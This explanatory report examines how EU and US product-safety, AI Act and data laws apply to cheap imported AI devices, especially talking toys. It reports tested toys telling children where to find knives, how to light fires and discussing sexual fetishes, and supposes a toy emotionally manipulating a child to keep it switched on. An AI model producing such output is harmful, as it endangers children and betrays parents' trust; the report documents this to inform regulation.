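# Enforcing AI safety requirements on imported consumer devices

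## How a cheap AI device gets from the factory to a buyer abroad

Public authorities protect consumers from dangerous goods by setting safety requirements, checking whether products on sale meet them, and ordering those that fail off the market. This system developed around goods that crossed borders in bulk and passed through an importer with a local address. Foreign sellers now list many cheap electronic devices on online marketplaces (services through which independent sellers make contracts with consumers) and post them straight to buyers in individual parcels. More and more of these devices also run on AI, so much of their speech and behavior depends on software on a remote server.

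The best-known cheap AI devices are physical toys that hold open-ended conversations using a generative AI model, usually run on a remote server. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) lists the features such toys have in common: free conversation, memory of earlier sessions and replies tailored to the child. The same trade includes home cameras that distinguish people from pets, children's watches that combine location tracking with a voice assistant, and companion robots that move around the home and talk. Toys have drawn most of the public attention, and China makes many of them. The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, put the number of AI toy companies operating there at over 1,500, according to SAN's *Dangerous imported AI toys on the market this holiday season*.

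### One bear, two buyers

In a hypothetical example, a company in Shenzhen makes a $45 talking plush bear advertised for ages 3 and up. A US company's AI model produces the bear's answers. A marketplace seller mails one bear to a buyer in Lyon and another to a buyer in Los Angeles. The price is low but plausible; a real AI panda in PIRG's 2026 tests cost $120, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

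The plush bear contains a battery, a microphone, a speaker and a chip with a Wi-Fi radio. In a typical design, almost everything that determines its answers is outside the bear. The bear records the child's question and sends it to a server, where software turns the speech into text. The server adds standing instructions (play a friendly bear, keep to subjects fit for a small child) and perhaps notes on earlier conversations, then sends it all to the AI model. The model returns a written reply, which a filter may check before another program turns it into speech for the bear's speaker to play. These instructions and filters are called guardrails, and they are meant to prevent unsuitable answers.

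The maker of a cheap AI device can be hard to identify. Many companies could be involved. *Smart play and companionship* (Zhang, 2025) reports that one AI toy conference in Shenzhen drew more than 600 toy manufacturers and hardware makers. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), the European Union's general law on checking products, defines the manufacturer as whoever makes a product, or has someone else design or make it, and markets it under their own name or trademark. If a brand hires a factory to make an AI teddy bear and sells it under the brand's own name, the manufacturer is therefore the brand rather than the factory.

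An app developer, in-house or hired, writes the phone app that connects the bear to the family's Wi-Fi, and often the server software as well. Parents may also read the child's conversations in the app. Common Sense Media, a US group that rates media for families, examined three toys for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), and two came with written transcripts.

The model provider, the company whose AI model produces the toy's answers, may know nothing about the toy. Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that when PIRG tried signing up for developer access at the large AI companies, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked only for basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers would use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot simulating an AI teddy bear on three of the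 platforms, in under 15 minutes each. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose makers claimed to use them. OpenAI allows some toymakers to use its models and has told PIRG that the toymakers are responsible for keeping minors safe.

The seller might be the maker, or a trader who bought a few hundred bears and has never tried one. The marketplace hosts the listing and usually handles the payment. If the seller keeps stock near the buyer, a warehouse company packs and sends the bears. Under EU law, such a company is a fulfilment service provider if it offers at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, and doesn't own the goods. The definition excludes postal and parcel carriers. A carrier takes the bear across the border, where customs officers may inspect it.

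EU law calls a business with legal duties for a product an "economic operator". The regulation lists the manufacturer, the manufacturer's authorised representative, the importer, the distributor, the fulfilment service provider, and anyone else on whom product law places duties. It does not name marketplaces or model providers. Christine Riefa, a consumer law specialist, told Fast Company South Africa (2025) that it is unclear who is liable if an AI toy goes wrong. The bear sent to Lyon may have no importer in the usual sense, only a customer who ordered it as a present.

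### Three kinds of hazard

The familiar hazards are physical, such as a lithium battery overheating, a child swallowing a magnet that has come loose, or fabric containing a legally restricted chemical.

Data and security hazards come from what a device collects and who else can access that data. In a letter to the US Federal Trade Commission, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), senators wrote that AI toys necessarily record information about children, partly through cameras and microphones, and that Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and third-party chatbots give outsiders more ways to reach the information. Common Sense Media found that toys were collecting voice recordings, transcripts and behavioural data in bedrooms, and that makers often shared the data or used it to train AI models. Other devices collect different sensitive data, such as a child's location from a watch or images of the inside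 of a house from a camera.

Behavioural hazards come from what the device says or does. Daily Voice reported that the $120 panda gave testers a ten-point list of places to find knives at home. A robot that drives into a toddler is also a behavioural hazard, as is, more controversially, a toy that leaves a child emotionally dependent on it. Common Sense Media regards this dependence as a main danger of AI toys and advises against them for children of 5 and under. Its testers inferred the risk from design features, such as toys that present themselves as friends, and from what is known about child development. Because they did not follow children over months of use, the attachment claim is much harder to turn into a legal limit than the claim about knives.

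The three categories describe where the danger starts, but dangers from different categories can cause the same injury. A child can burn a hand when the bear's battery overheats, or after the bear explains how to light a match. A laboratory that takes the bear apart can find the cause of the first burn but not the second.

Product safety law developed around physical hazards, partly because for a long time toys had few others. In *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, Pendley (2026), a trial lawyer arguing for stricter testing, points out that the rules are based on how children play. Regulators limit the size of parts because small children put things in their mouths, and they care about materials because children chew their toys and sleep with them.

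Physical hazards are also well suited to testing. A technician can pull on a teddy bear's button eye with a set force and, if it comes off, check whether it fits inside a gauge about the size of a small child's throat. Another laboratory should get the same result. Bears from one production run are alike and stay that way in the box, so a handful of samples can represent ten thousand.

The legal definition of risk is wider than that. Under the EU regulation, a product presents a risk if it could harm health and safety, consumer protection, public security or other public interests beyond what is reasonable and acceptable in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. But the product legislation must protect the interest at stake, so an inspector who objects to what the toy bear says about matches still needs a rule that covers what a toy says.

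### Checks before sale and after it

The maker does most of the checking before the bear goes on sale. The law states a requirement in broad terms, for example that a toy must not endanger the child who plays with it. A safety standard turns this into numbers and test methods, such as how much lead is too much and how hard to pull on the eye. Standards bodies write the standards, usually with industry involvement. Many standards are voluntary, but following one is normally the simplest way to show that a product is lawful.

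Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets its legal requirements. Depending on the product, the maker does it alone or brings in an outside body. For toys and electronics in the EU, the maker draws up technical documents, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is the maker's own statement, and no official has to approve the product first. The European Commission explains the system in its "Blue Guide". The guide is not binding, but ICAEW (2022) describes it as key to interpreting the rules. The Commission revised it in 2022, partly because of online trade and software updates.

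In market surveillance, public authorities check products that are on sale or about to be. EU authorities must check documents and, where appropriate, examine samples physically and in the laboratory. They cannot test everything, so the regulation requires them to choose what to check according to risk, taking account of the known hazards of that kind of product, the company's past record, consumer complaints and media reports. If the authority in Madrid finds the bear non-compliant, authorities in France and other EU countries must presume the same unless they conclude otherwise after their own investigation, but the decision has no legal force in Los Angeles.

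The maker's documents give an inspector something to check, and the chance of an inspection gives the maker a reason to test the device honestly. A seller with no office, stock or assets in the buyer's country has much less reason to do so, and printing a CE mark on a label costs almost nothing.

### Where an authority could step in

Someone could stop the bear at several points between the factory and the buyer. The powers to do so differ between France and the United States, and some of the actions below would depend on cooperation rather than an order.

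| Where | Who has control | What an authority could try |
|---|---|---|
| Design and production in Shenzhen | Maker | Ask for the technical documents and test reports |
| The server that produces the answers | App developer, model provider | Seek stronger guardrails, or an end to the maker's access to the model |
| The listing | Seller, marketplace | Buy a bear and test it; seek removal of the listing |
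| Stock held near the buyer | Warehouse company | Stop the remaining bears from leaving |
| The border | Carrier, customs | Hold the parcel and examine it |
| The child's bedroom | Family, with the maker still running the software | Warn the family; seek a recall or a software repair |

Under product law, a withdrawal stops a product that is still in the supply chain, while a recall is a measure to get back, repair or refund a product that consumers already have. A recall is usually harder because somebody has to find those consumers.

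A French authority can act before a parcel arrives, because the EU regulation treats a product offered online as made available on the market once the offer targets buyers in the EU. Relevant signs include where the seller delivers, which languages the buyer can use and how the buyer can pay. A page in French that offers delivery to Lyon very probably meets this test, though a website does not meet it just because people in Lyon can open it.

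Marketplaces can also act without an order, as two of the largest did at the end of 2026. After PIRG's tests and a letter from more than 150 organisations and experts, Amazon removed AI toys from Miko, Curio, GoLabs and other brands, according to Giella (2026) in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*. Amazon said that brands needed prior approval to sell AI toys and had to meet extra safety and privacy requirements. By 4 December eBay had followed, according to *Breaking News*, an announcement by Verghese (2026) for Fairplay, the children's advocacy group behind the letter. The seller of the invented bear would therefore need a marketplace without such a policy, or a listing that escaped notice. A listing could well escape notice, since Fairplay told Giella that a few AI toys had slipped through at Amazon. AI companions marketed to adults were also still on sale there.

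### What a customs officer cannot see

An officer who opens the parcel finds a plush animal, a battery, a charging cable and a label. The officer might notice a missing warning or a badly made battery, but cannot see whether the toy's AI has weak guardrails. Two identical-looking bears from the same carton could use different models, only one of which has adequate guardrails.

Older talking toys were easier to check before sale. *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Mattel's Hello Barbie picked its replies from more than 8,000 prerecorded lines. Someone could read all of them before the doll went on sale. A generative model has no such script. In the same study, 76 children aged 7 to 9 configured AI versions of their own toys. The paper stresses that the settings do not fully determine how the character behaves, since the model may add traits nobody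 specified or drop ones the designer wanted to keep. A toy company writing instructions for a model faces the same limit, so an inspector who read those instructions would not learn everything the toy might say.

Even the printed age can mislead an officer who sees only the box. Common Sense Media found cuddly, colourful toys labelled 13+ whose advertising showed children aged 3 to 8.

The other difference is that the bear can change after the sale, as a real one already has. In November 2025 PIRG reported that Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore-based company FoloToy, would discuss sexual fetishes and explain how to light a fire. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the bear used, suspended FoloToy's access, and the company moved to another provider, according to PIRG's account in LexisNexis. Santa Clara University records that FoloToy took the bear off sale and brought it back a week later, after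 what the company called a rigorous review. When PIRG tested Kumma again for its 2026 report, Pendley writes, FoloToy had fixed the earlier problems, but it was less clear which model was producing the answers.

It is still unclear why FoloToy advertises access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models when OpenAI told PIRG that the company remains cut off. Landymore considers three explanations: the advertising is false, FoloToy opened a new account under another name, or it uses one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The last would matter most to an authority, because a provider can close an account but cannot switch off a copy of a model that runs on somebody else's server.

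Manufacturers can change a toy remotely, for better or worse. FoloToy improved an unsafe bear without anyone having to send it back, but another company could make a safe toy worse overnight, on purpose or by switching to a cheaper model. Pendley wants manufacturers to pay for a new safety evaluation before any change of AI provider, conversational features or filtering software reaches children. Few people would object to such a rule for a change of fabric, but with software an authority first has to find out that something changed. PIRG examined the bear two years in a row and could not establish which model it used.

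## Deciding which European Union rules the device must meet

An inspector can act on what the Lyon bear says only if a rule covers its speech. The EU has no single law for AI devices. Its product laws divide goods by type and by risk, so the bear is a toy under one act, radio equipment under another and a product containing AI under a third. Each act has its own requirements and start date.

### The toy rules that apply until 2030

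The inspector would first ask whether the bear is legally a toy, because a law for a specific kind of product takes precedence over general safety law. For now, the Toy Safety Directive (2009/48/EC) determines this. It has applied since July 2011, according to the European Commission's *Toy safety* page, and covers products intended for play by children under 14, even if they have other uses. A bear advertised for ages 3 and up is clearly covered. So are the cuddly toys labelled 13+ that Common Sense Media found, because a 13-year-old is still under 14 and the intended age depends on what a parent could reasonably assume from the toy's functions, size and features.

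The directive's detailed requirements cover physical and mechanical hazards, flammability, chemicals, electricity, hygiene and radioactivity. They limit the bear's volume to protect children's hearing, but they don't cover what it says. The directive also has a catch-all clause under which a toy must not endanger the safety or health of its users or anyone else when it is used as intended or in a foreseeable way, bearing in mind how children behave. An inspector could use this clause against a bear that explains how to light a match, since small children can be expected to ask a talking bear about almost anything. But no detailed requirement defines an unsafe answer, so the authority would have to argue for itself that the bear's answer was unsafe.

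Makers may assess a toy's conformity themselves if they have followed harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has officially recognised, for every relevant safety requirement. If those standards do not exist, or the maker has applied only some of them, a notified body (an independent testing organisation approved by an EU government) must examine a sample of the toy. The toy standards include tests for small parts, flammability and electrical safety, but none for conversation. It is debatable whether this gap means a notified body must examine the bear, and the same question arises under the AI Act.

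### General safety law for the risks that toy law leaves out

The General Product Safety Regulation (EU) 2023/988 has applied to consumer products since 13 December 2024. Where a product has its own EU safety law, as toys do, the regulation's general safety requirement covers only the risks that law leaves out. The regulation involves no certification or CE mark.

Several of the factors the regulation lists for judging safety apply to the bear. One is the effect of items outside the product that determine, change or complete the way it works, which fairly describes the server and the AI model. Others are the product's evolving, learning and predictive functions, and the cybersecurity features it needs if an outside attack could make it unsafe. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, add that the assessment of connected products should take account of mental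 health, particularly children's. Recitals help courts and authorities interpret a law but create no duties.

The maker would struggle to argue that dangerous speech falls outside product safety, because one of the two laws applies either way. If the toy directive's catch-all clause covers the risk from the bear's answers, the inspector can use the directive. If the clause covers only physical hazards, as the maker might contend, the general regulation applies to that risk instead. A maker could still contest this reading, but it would have to explain why neither law covers an answer that leads a child to burn a hand.

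Proving that a device poses a risk is harder than finding the rule that applies to it. EU law defines risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. An authority can use a transcript to prove that a toy listed places to find knives, but it would still have to argue how likely a child is to get such an answer and act on it. A case about emotional dependence would be even harder to prove.

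Home cameras and most children's watches are not toys, so the general regulation is the inspector's main safety law for what their AI does.

### The new toy regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) will replace the toy directive. The law firm MAAK says it applies from 1 August 2030. Stock that meets the old directive before then can stay on the market, according to Eduverse's *Toy Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/2509)*.

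Much of the new law concerns chemicals, but it also keeps the catch-all safety clause and the directive's rule that a toy must comply throughout its foreseeable period of use. That rule matters for a toy bear whose software changes after sale. Before selling a toy, the maker must carry out a safety assessment. If the toy also falls under the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act or the radio equipment directive, the assessment must consider children's particular vulnerabilities. The maker must update the assessment when relevant information appears, which would presumably include a consumer group's published test.

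Mental health appears in a recital, under which the assessment should consider it "where appropriate" for digitally connected toys. In the European Parliament's *Toy safety* announcement, this is something manufacturers "should" ensure. The binding articles refer to "health" without limiting it to the body, so an authority could reasonably read them as including mental health, but they set no threshold for a child's emotional attachment to a toy bear.

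The European Union's new toy regulation contains no detailed AI requirements. A recital states that the regulation should not lay down particular safety requirements for hazards from AI in toys, because such toys must comply with the AI Act. The regulation also leaves cybersecurity and privacy to the radio and cybersecurity laws.

The certification rules are still written for products that stay much the same. A notified body's certificate needs review every five years, and sooner if the manufacturing process, raw materials or components change. A language model on another company's server is arguably a component, but the rules leave this unclear. The European Parliament's *A new legislative framework for products* (October 2025) called for conformity assessment to cover updates, connectivity and AI that can alter a product's essential characteristics after sale.

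From 2030 each toy model must also have a digital product passport, an online record that buyers and authorities can open through a code or similar marking on the toy or its label. It replaces the declaration of conformity, and the maker must keep it accurate and available for ten years, even if the company that created it goes bankrupt. One passport can also serve as the declaration under the AI Act and the radio rules. The maker takes responsibility for the toy's compliance by creating the passport, but nobody has to approve the contents first. Inspectors would get the paperwork much faster than today, but they would still need to test the toy.

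Under the European Union's toy regulation, authorities can act against a dangerous toy even if it meets all the detailed requirements. If national authorities deal with such a risk in different ways, and no other procedure under the regulation can address it, the Commission may order measures for a whole category of toys, which could one day include talking toys.

### Radio and cybersecurity rules

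The bear's Wi-Fi chip makes it radio equipment. Since 1 August 2025, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30 has required internet-connected radio equipment to avoid harming networks and, if it handles personal data, to protect that data and the user's privacy. Equipment that can transfer money must also protect against fraud. A bear that sends a child's voice to a server has to meet the privacy requirement.

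The maker can itself certify the bear if it fully applies the EN 18031 series, the harmonised standards for these requirements. The Commission recognised these standards with restrictions. A maker that lets users skip setting a password, for example, cannot rely on the standards for that point and needs a notified body to assess the device. Another restriction covers parents' control over access to toys. Makers of cheap devices often favour easy set-up, so these restrictions could send quite a few devices to a notified body.

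The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, configure them securely by default and provide security updates during a support period, normally at least five years. The Act also covers remote data processing that the manufacturer designed, or had designed under its responsibility, if the product needs it to perform a function. This would often include server software that an app developer wrote for the bear's brand, but probably not an AI model that a separate company offers to everyone.

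Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Union's toy regulation, the Act classes connected toys that speak, film or track location as "important" products. These toys need third-party assessment unless the manufacturer has applied suitable harmonised standards, common specifications or a European cybersecurity certification scheme.

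Neither law limits what the bear itself says. The maker has a cybersecurity problem if a stranger can connect to the bear and talk to the child through its speaker, but if the bear's model brings up knives unprompted and nobody has interfered with it, the inspector has to apply other rules.

### The AI Act's ban and its disclosure duty

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies in stages. Article 5 has prohibited certain practices since 2 February 2025. These include selling or using an AI system that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

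A distorting effect is enough, even if the maker did not intend it. The other elements are harder to meet. A bear that answers a question about matches has given dangerous information, but it is not obvious that it has exploited the child's age. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices give the much clearer example of a toy that keeps children playing by rewarding them for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. A bear that pleads with a lonely child not to switch it off falls between these two cases. The authority would need evidence of significant harm, which research on attachment to AI toys has not yet provided.

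Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, which later amendments did not change (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). A parent who bought an "AI bear" knows what it is, but a three-year-old may not. Under the Act's recitals, providers should take account of users' age where a system is intended for vulnerable groups, so a sentence on the box looks inadequate for a toy that talks to children who cannot read. The bear could tell the child that it is a computer, though this is in tension with an instruction to play a friendly bear.

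Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated audio so that software can detect it. Neither duty makes the device's answers safe, since a toy bear could disclose that it is an AI, mark its audio correctly and still tell a user where to find knives.

### When a talking toy is high-risk

The AI Act's most demanding requirements for products apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Makers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documents and logs, allow human oversight, and achieve adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. These rules are the most likely to make a toymaker test a toy's conversations before sale.

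Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product. That law must also require third-party conformity assessment of the product. Annex I includes the laws on toys and radio equipment.

The bear's conversational AI is normally part of the bear rather than a separate toy, so the rules it must meet depend on whether it is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified in July 2026 that a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger health and safety.

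An AI filter that stops the bear from explaining how to light matches has a protective purpose. But providers define the purpose of their own systems in instructions, technical documents and sales material, so a maker might describe the same filter as a way to keep the bear in character. A maker might also leave out the filter, and then there would be no protective component to classify.

Under the failure part of the definition, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count incorrect outputs as a possible failure and include mental harm, such as trauma that significantly affects a person's ordinary activities. The danger must be more than theoretical. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* advises providers to consider guardrails against realistic failures, because such failures can make a system high-risk whatever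 its stated purpose. PIRG's conversations with real toys are fairly good evidence that dangerous answers are realistic.

A maker could reasonably argue that an open-ended talking bear contains no safety component. Most of the Commission's examples concern physical processes, such as AI that adjusts combustion in a gas appliance and could cause a carbon monoxide leak. A model that correctly explains how to light a match has arguably not malfunctioned, and the child would still need to find matches. This argument is weaker for a product meant for 3-year-olds, because a correct answer can still be a serious failure. On balance, the bear probably does contain a safety component, but the guidelines do not directly discuss such a toy when they explain failure.

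Other toys are easier to classify. In *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, datalawgy reports that AI that recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component. AI that only chooses which checked, recorded lines a doll plays would probably not be one either. AI that stops a toy robot from hitting a toddler is a safety component on any reading of the term.

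Whether a toy meets the third-party condition can depend on how carefully its maker assesses it. Toy law requires a notified body if harmonised standards do not cover all the relevant safety requirements. A careful maker that lists dangerous conversation in its safety assessment will find no toy standard for it, and so seems to need a notified body. A careless maker that leaves conversation out can claim that the standards cover everything and certify the toy without one. If only toys that actually go to a notified body were high-risk, the careless maker would escape the AI Act's requirements because its assessment was poor.

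The Commission reads the law differently. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports its view that a maker's choice to assess its own product after applying harmonised standards does not remove the high-risk classification. The Commission bases this on a similar statement in a recital of the new toy regulation. On this reading, the option to self-assess under toy law does not affect the third-party condition, and the bear's status depends on whether its AI is a safety component.

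The Omnibus supports that reading. It states that high-risk classification does not affect a manufacturer's choice of assessment procedure under product law, including the option to rely on standards. That sentence would be largely pointless if every self-assessed product fell outside the high-risk category. The guidelines are not binding. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026, with a final version due by the end of the year.

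Under the Omnibus, an assessment by a notified body does not meet the condition if it is required solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. A privacy check on the bear's Wi-Fi functions would probably be excluded for this reason. An assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act does not count either, because Annex I does not include that Act.

A toy could also be high-risk because of what its AI is used for. Annex III of the AI Act lists uses that are normally high-risk whatever the product, including recognising emotions from biometric data. A teddy bear designed to detect sadness in a child's voice may therefore be high-risk even if its AI is not a safety component. The rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027, eight months before the rules for AI in regulated products.

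Under the European Union's Omnibus, the manufacturer of a high-risk device may still assess it itself if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's high-risk requirements, as well as the standards that product law calls for. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the AI. Toy laboratories that meet certain conditions may do this assessment, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

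### What the Digital Omnibus changed for toys

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), EU lawmakers separated it from a wider package and hurried it through so that the new deadlines would apply before the old deadline of 2 August.

EU lawmakers moved the start of the high-risk rules for AI in toys and other regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The new date is fixed and will not move automatically if standards are late again.

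The AI Act divides the product laws in Annex I into Section A, where its high-risk requirements apply directly, and Section B, where they take effect through amendments to each product law. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B and left toys in Section A. Disagreement over the Annex I list delayed the political agreement, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A home robot that legally counts as machinery will therefore get its AI requirements from an amended machinery law, also by 2 August 2028, while a robot sold as a toy stays under the AI Act itself.

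Two less noticed changes could affect the bear. The company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk product must agree in writing with the product's maker on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. At present a toymaker may have little more than a developer account. The Omnibus also made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, but it excluded AI related to Annex I products, so national authorities would still supervise the bear even if the same company made both the toy and its model.

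### Which rules cover the bear's speech now

An inspector in December 2026 would find these rules, some of which have not started.

| Law | What it could do about the bear's speech | Who checks before sale | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Safety Directive | Forbid answers that endanger health or safety | Maker, or notified body where standards fall short | July 2011 |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Cover dangers that toy law leaves out | Maker | 13 December 2024 |
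| AI Act, Article 5 | Ban harmful exploitation of a child's age | Maker | 2 February 2025 |
| Radio cybersecurity rules | Nothing about content; protect recordings and networks | Maker or notified body | 1 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Require disclosure that the bear is AI | Maker | 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Nothing about content; require secure design and updates | Maker or notified body | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for most duties |
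| AI Act, high-risk rules | Require risk management and testing, if the bear is high-risk | Maker or notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| New toy regulation | Forbid dangerous answers; require an assessment that considers children's vulnerabilities | Maker or notified body | 1 August 2030 |

A bear that gives instructions for lighting a fire is already open to challenge under the safety clauses in toy and general product law. Sexual conversation is harder to challenge, because the inspector would have to argue that it endangers a child's mental health or meets the strict terms of Article 5. The Omnibus added two bans on AI-generated sexual material, which took effect on 2 December 2026, but they cover intimate depictions of identifiable people and child sexual abuse material. They would not normally apply to a teddy bear chatting about fetishes, as Kumma did.

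No EU rule yet specifically requires the maker to test the bear's AI for dangerous answers before sale. The high-risk rules would come closest.

### The argument over the delay

The European Union's Omnibus justifies the postponement mainly by the lack of standards and of working national authorities. The law firm Freshfields also considered the original timetable difficult because the standards would not be ready. This argument is serious because, without AI standards, makers of high-risk toys could not assess their own products and would all need notified bodies to do it. Few of those bodies would have had time to prepare. Small companies that tried to follow the law would have paid the most, while a seller in Shenzhen that ignores it would hardly have been affected.

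The other justification is that a manufacturer might have to assess the same risk under both product law and the AI Act, and prepare two sets of documents. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's requirements there.

That justification fits toys badly. The new toy regulation contains no specific requirements for AI hazards because lawmakers expected the AI Act to supply them. A recital in the European Union's Omnibus even says that the AI Act's high-risk requirements complement product law "without duplicating" it, since they address problems such as unpredictable model behaviour. There may be some paperwork to merge, but the toy regulation has no rule on conversation for the AI Act to duplicate.

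Some high-risk duties also don't need a finished standard. A toymaker can already record the risks it has considered, log failures and test how its toy bear answers obvious questions about knives and matches. Lawmakers could have applied such duties earlier to products for small children and postponed formal certification, but they delayed all the duties while the toys were already on sale.

The delay also lasts beyond 2028 for many products. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk device before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A maker could launch a toy bear in July 2028 and sell it for years. Switching to a different AI model might well count as a significant change, but an inspector might not find out about it.

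## Deciding which American and British rules the device must meet

The bear in the parcel to Los Angeles falls under different laws. The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. One federal agency deals with the physical safety of toys, another with children's data and a third with radio equipment, and states can add their own rules. California has banned the bear from 1 January 2027.

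### The certificate and the toy standard

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972 to protect the public from unreasonable risks of injury from consumer products. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018) lists the CPSC's tools as monitoring, research, investigations, standard-setting and enforcement. The CPSC can order a recall, and a court can order the seizure of a product that presents an imminent risk of death or severe injury.

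An EU toymaker can often assess its own toy. In the United States, according to CPSC's *Third Party Testing*, a laboratory that the agency accepts must test every children's product, and the agency has accepted more than 600 laboratories worldwide. Congress introduced this requirement in 2008, after the toy recalls of 2007. The American manufacturer or the importer then issues a children's product certificate, which lists the rules the product meets and the laboratory that tested it. Since July 2026 most importers have had to file the certificate data electronically, but when a bear is posted straight to a family, there is no obvious importer to file it.

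The laboratory tests the bear against ASTM F963, a standard that the private body ASTM International writes with industry, consumer groups and technical experts. CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024) made the 2023 edition mandatory. The standard covers hazards such as small parts, magnets, batteries, noise and flammability. It has no test for conversation, so a bear that tells a child where to find matches could still pass.

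ASTM's committee could change that without a new act of Congress. When ASTM revises the standard, the revision normally becomes law 180 days after ASTM notifies the CPSC, unless the agency finds that it does not improve safety.

The age on the label matters more in the US than in the EU. ASTM F963 covers toys for children under 14, but under CPSC guidance only products meant primarily for children 12 or younger need third-party testing and certification. Makers therefore have a reason to label a toy 13+. The label may not exempt the toy, because the CPSC also considers packaging, advertising and how people commonly see the product. The cuddly toys labelled 13+ but advertised with children aged 3 to 8 would probably still need a certificate.

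### Can harmful speech be a "substantial product hazard"?

The CPSC would have to find a "substantial product hazard" to recall a bear that passed its tests. The U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards* defines this as either a violation of a safety rule that creates a substantial risk of injury, or a defect that creates such a risk because of the pattern of the defect, the number of products sold, the severity of the risk or other factors. No federal safety rule covers what a toy says, so the agency would have to show that the bear's answers are a defect.

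The acting chairman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) told a toy industry audience that injury has always meant physical injury and that the CPSC is "not a content regulator" (Feldman, 2026, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*). He said it had no authority to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm. He also excluded physical harm "not proximately caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation". He added that the agency's data had shown no real-world injuries to children from AI in toys.

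The best argument against Feldman's position is that the bear's speech can itself be a defect. A child who burns a hand after the bear explains how to strike a match has a physical injury, and talking is how the bear operates. A defect also need not be a broken part. The CPSC's interpretive rules on these hazards give the example of a power tool sold without adequate instructions and warnings, which is defective even if nobody has reported an injury. If a tool can be defective because of its instructions, it is hard to see why a toy for three-year-olds could never be defective because of the dangerous things it says.

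In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*, three senators cited toys that helped testers find matches and knives. They asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) what further authority it would need from Congress.

Causation is the main difficulty for the senators' side. The child still has to find the matches and strike one, and a court might treat that as a separate cause. American courts have also been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims by two people who picked and ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. An agency that could recall a bear for its answers might next want to recall a children's book, which free speech law would make very difficult.

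A court may treat a missing guardrail as a design flaw, unlike a wrong sentence in a book. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The CPSC could make a similar argument against a bear sold to small children without a working filter. That argument looks reasonable if the bear talks to children about matches and knives, but weak if the harm is emotional dependence, because federal law defines risk of injury as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness.

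None of this helps an inspector while the agency refuses to bring the case. Arnold & Porter's *Feldman's Enforcement-First Message* (2026) reported in February that four seats on the commission were empty and that its functions might move to the US health department, a change that would require legislation. Feldman set out his view in a speech, not a binding rule, so a later chairman could take a different one.

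### Children's data and claims on the box

Feldman pointed to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, as an existing framework for connected toys. A company whose online service is directed to children under 13 must tell parents what it collects and get their verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information, including voice recordings. The FTC makes an exception for audio that a company uses only in place of typed words and deletes immediately afterwards, but this would not cover a toymaker that keeps recordings.

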